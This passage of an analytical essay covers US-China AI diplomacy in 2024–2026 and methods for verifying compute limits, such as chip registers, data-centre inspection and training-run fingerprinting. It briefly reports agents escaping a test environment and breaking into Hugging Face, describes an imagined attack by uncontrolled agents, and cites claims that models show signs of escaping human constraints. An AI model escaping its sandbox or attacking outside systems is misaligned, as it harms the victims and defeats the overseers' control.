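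The precedent applies best to AI when the help is a separate safeguard. A system for stopping a runaway agent resembles a PAL in that it can be added to a model without making the model more capable. OpenAI has already publicly described how its own stop system works. The Pakistani case also applies, because a government that trusts its off switch may let AI make more decisions.

The comparison with permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, fits alignment training badly. Training a model to follow instructions is a large part of what makes it useful, whereas a PAL doesn't change what a bomb does once it is unlocked. A warhead in storage also can't work around its lock, as an advanced AI might. The United States had a working lock before it offered the design to anyone, but nobody has an equivalent for advanced AI. For now, American and Chinese developers could share little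 more than accounts of their failures and some partly tested repairs, so they would give up fairly little by helping each other. If either country discovered how to make a superintelligence follow instructions, sharing that method would do the most to prevent a disaster abroad, but the country would also have the most reason to keep it secret.

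## What the United States and China have agreed and what could be checked

Engineers in rival countries can learn from each other's published failures without a treaty, but a government that wants to limit how a rival uses AI needs a promise from that rival and a way to check whether it has been kept. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither had agreed to limit the AI it builds.

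### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first talks on the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and now at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before President Biden left office.

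In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement would still let an AI system judge whether incoming missiles are real and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might have little else to go on.

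President Trump visited Beijing for a summit from 13 to 15 May 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to new talks on AI safety after the summit but had announced few details by July. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who wants the talks because they show Americans where China is succeeding and failing. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would hesitate to describe an accident. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the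 upper hand.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

The first session of the new talks took place shortly before the Washington summit, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced the session on 24 September and said it would follow up through the same trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. The officials who discuss AI accidents are therefore also negotiating tariffs, and a dispute over one could easily delay the other.

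Trump and Xi met on 24 and 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the 25th, and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both documents' passages on AI.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
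| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for warnings | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the American title doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

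Both passages leave out details that matter more than the differences between them. Neither government defined an incident, named the office that would send or receive a warning, or set a deadline for sending one. Neither promised to limit its models, chips or weapons, or to let anyone inspect them. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting.

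Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such a link works only if the other side answers, and when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), though China's one-page statement gave few details.

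Whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have required a warning depends on the missing definition. A rule covering any agent that escapes its test environment would have required one, but a rule covering only harm to the other country would not have, because OpenAI's agents attacked an American company. Even under the broader rule, the US government could not have warned China until OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, and even Australia heard late about the intrusion there. A channel between the two governments needs a law in each country that makes companies tell their own government quickly, and neither government mentioned such a law.

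The channel could still be very useful in a case like the imagined attack on the port of Shanghai, where agents that nobody directs do damage that looks deliberate. An early call from Washington admitting that a company had lost control of the agents would be more believable than the same explanation offered after Beijing had traced them to the United States, though the call would not prove that the attack was unintended.

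### What happened in November

Bessent's speech in New York on the evening of 10 November described talks with China that had already begun, and there was no separate launch that month. He said the United States had begun "by establishing a new dialogue with China", meaning the dialogue agreed in September. The next day, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian agency Sputnik, reported the speech as news that the two countries had launched their talks. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), from China's state news agency, reported the same speech but said the countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue.

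In the speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,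 Bessent says* (2026).

An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions goes well beyond the promise made in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons, if both governments mean it. But the claim that they agreed to this comes from an American official's television interview. Nikkei Asia's *APEC live* (2026) summarises the Chinese version of the meeting, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for better coordination on its risks, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer approved the general plan a month earlier.

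Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risk. The meeting was a natural occasion to bring Russia into the Lima promise. Nikkei's account of their joint statement covers nuclear weapons, oil, the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, but not AI.

By early December, neither government had published the results of a separate November session. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month, in a caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

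### How each government describes the danger

Xi has used much the same words at each meeting. In Washington, ABC News reports, he said the two countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". That phrase could cover both an escaped AI system and a Chinese chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

The November essay in *Qiushi* that warned of a threat to human survival was much more specific. Its English title is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and the threat to survival could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party is unlikely to have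 printed the claim in *Qiushi* if it considered it absurd, but printing it is far from adopting it as policy.

American officials differ more openly among themselves. Bessent speaks of shared risks and of the two countries warning each other about serious incidents. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Mills reports that after the Washington summit Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and regarded the Justice Department as its main guardrail. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen summit Trump said he would not allow strong regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

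In public, Beijing now sounds more worried about losing control of AI than the White House does. But each government still suspects the other of using safety to hold it back, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Public statements can't show whether a government fears losing control, because one that only wanted to slow its rival would also call for human control of AI.

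China is also building its own forum. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, to promote shared rules and wider access to the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times. The organization could spread Chinese standards and models, but it can't restrain OpenAI or Anthropic unless the United States agrees.

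On 23 September, while Xi was arriving in Washington, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council's ambassadors on the dangers of AI. On paper, the Council can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so a binding rule would first require an agreement between them, which they have not made.

### What an inspector could find out

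A binding limit would need verification, a way for each state to check that the other is keeping the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) observes that states may be unwilling to sign an AI agreement unless they can check that others are complying. Game-theory models of a pause similarly suggest that each side has to be able to see quickly that the other has stopped.

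Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ten times the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights. If each H100 chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size would keep 300,000 of them busy for a little over three months. An inspector would have to find out how many chips the other country had, where they were and what they were doing.

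| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large stocks, and chips that go missing after registration | Chips smuggled or made in secret before the count began | Partly: makers and customs offices keep records, but no shared register exists |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a building holds and how they are connected | Small hidden sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes for the counting, if the host lets inspectors in |
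| Monitoring training runs | A forbidden run on registered chips | Runs on hidden chips, and gains from better methods | Only in research so far |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and faked records | Projects whose few members stay loyal or afraid | Partly within some countries, hardly at all between rivals |

Counting is easiest for new chips, because so few factories make the best ones. Inspectors could compare each factory's output with a register of buyers, and later visit some of the buyers to see whether the chips were still there. Chips that already exist are harder to count. The middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If those were all H100s working together, they could finish the example run in about seven months without appearing on any register. Many are older chips scattered among small buyers, but that estimate suggests how large an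 error in the first count could be. American inspectors would also need the production records of Chinese factories, and Chinese inspectors would need those of TSMC in Taiwan, which may be politically harder to get.

Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 300,000 H100s would use over 400 megawatts, about as much as a small city. One with 10,000 would need roughly 15 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. An inspector inside the building could count the chips and look at the cables connecting them. If the chips had fast links only within small groups, the site would be badly suited to training one large model.

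Rivals have accepted inspectors in sensitive places before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside an American plant in Utah. Because missiles are large, the inspectors could watch what came out of the gates. An AI inspector would have to look inside, where the other side's companies keep the trade secrets they most fear losing.

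Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes the best-known scheme for checking the computation itself. Chips training a model occasionally save a fingerprint of its weights, and the developer keeps a full record of the training. An inspector later picks some chips at random, asks the developer which part of the training produced each fingerprint, and reruns a short stretch to see whether the result matches. A developer that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain.

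The inspector doesn't have to check many chips. If a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. If a million chips are registered, 1 per cent is 10,000, and 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to finish the example run. Anyone who wanted to finish much sooner would have to use far more chips and would be easier to catch. Sampling can't detect runs on chips that are missing from the register, so monitoring depends on an accurate count.

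The scheme also depends on fingerprints that a hostile owner can't forge, and on comparisons that allow for the tiny differences that arise when the same computation is run honestly on different machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, which use security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and staff. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on these in combination, but many of the devices don't yet exist or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. Features built into American chips would also face suspicion in China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip. A separate device that engineers from both countries had designed and taken apart would probably be easier to accept.

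Like the thresholds in the chip rules, a fixed limit would become less effective as training methods improved, so the two governments would have to lower it regularly, and argue about it each time. Scher and colleagues want much tighter control, with monitoring of any cluster that has more computing power than 16 H100s. That would cover nearly everything that matters, including most copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would put inspectors in universities and ordinary companies all over the world.

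Engineers can reveal things that instruments miss, such as whether a project exists, what it is for and whether its records have been falsified. Since the start of 2026, California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But no such law would protect an American who reported a secret project to Beijing, or a Chinese engineer who reported one to Washington, because both governments would treat the disclosure as espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An agreement could let staff speak privately to inspectors and promise them a safe home abroad, but that promise would do little to reassure someone whose parents had to stay behind.

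### Promises about building and promises about use

Most of what Trump, Biden and Xi have agreed so far concerns how AI is used, and a forbidden use may take a second and leave nothing that an outsider can see. A forbidden training run is easier to detect because it takes months, fills a building and leaves records.

| Promise | What breaking it would involve | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
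| Not to train models above a set size | Hundreds of thousands of chips, busy for months | Largely, once the monitoring devices work |
| Not to publish the weights of dangerous models | A public download | Yes, now |
| To test models before release | Skipping a test or faking the result | Partly, if inspectors may run tests themselves |
| To warn of serious incidents | Saying nothing | Only when somebody else discovers the incident |
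| To keep people in control of nuclear launches | A change to secret software or procedures | No |
| To involve people in military decisions that use AI | An officer who approves without judging | No |

To check the Lima promise, the United States and China would have to inspect each other's nuclear command systems. Neither country would allow this, because the inspectors would also learn how to disable the system. Even a perfect inspection could be out of date the next day, since a technician could load different software overnight.

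Another problem with the Shenzhen promise is that the person may be present and still decide nothing. An officer who receives 80 recommended targets an hour, for example, has 45 seconds for each. A visitor would see the officer press a button every time. To find out whether the officer had any real say, the visitor would need to know how often the officer refused recommendations, and on what information. Armed forces could sensibly keep such records for their own use, but they would be very reluctant to show them to a rival.

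Some uses of AI leave more evidence than others. In a commercial data centre, a monitoring device could compare the fingerprint of the model customers are using with a list of models that have passed their tests. A cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid is visible to its victims, though they may never prove who launched it. The least visible uses are those within a state's own army and police, which are also the uses foreigners would most like to check.

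An unverifiable promise can still have some effect. Neither government gains by letting software start a nuclear war, so each has its own reason to keep the Lima promise, and an officer who objects to an automated system can cite the president's public statement. But such a promise is a poor basis for restraint where cheating would bring an advantage. If AI picks targets better and faster than people do, an army that secretly removes people from targeting decisions will expect to win more battles, and it will suspect that its rival has reached the same conclusion.

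A limit on building advanced AI would indirectly restrain some uses, because no army can use a superintelligence that nobody has trained. It would change little about drones, surveillance and hacking, since both countries can already use their current models for these.
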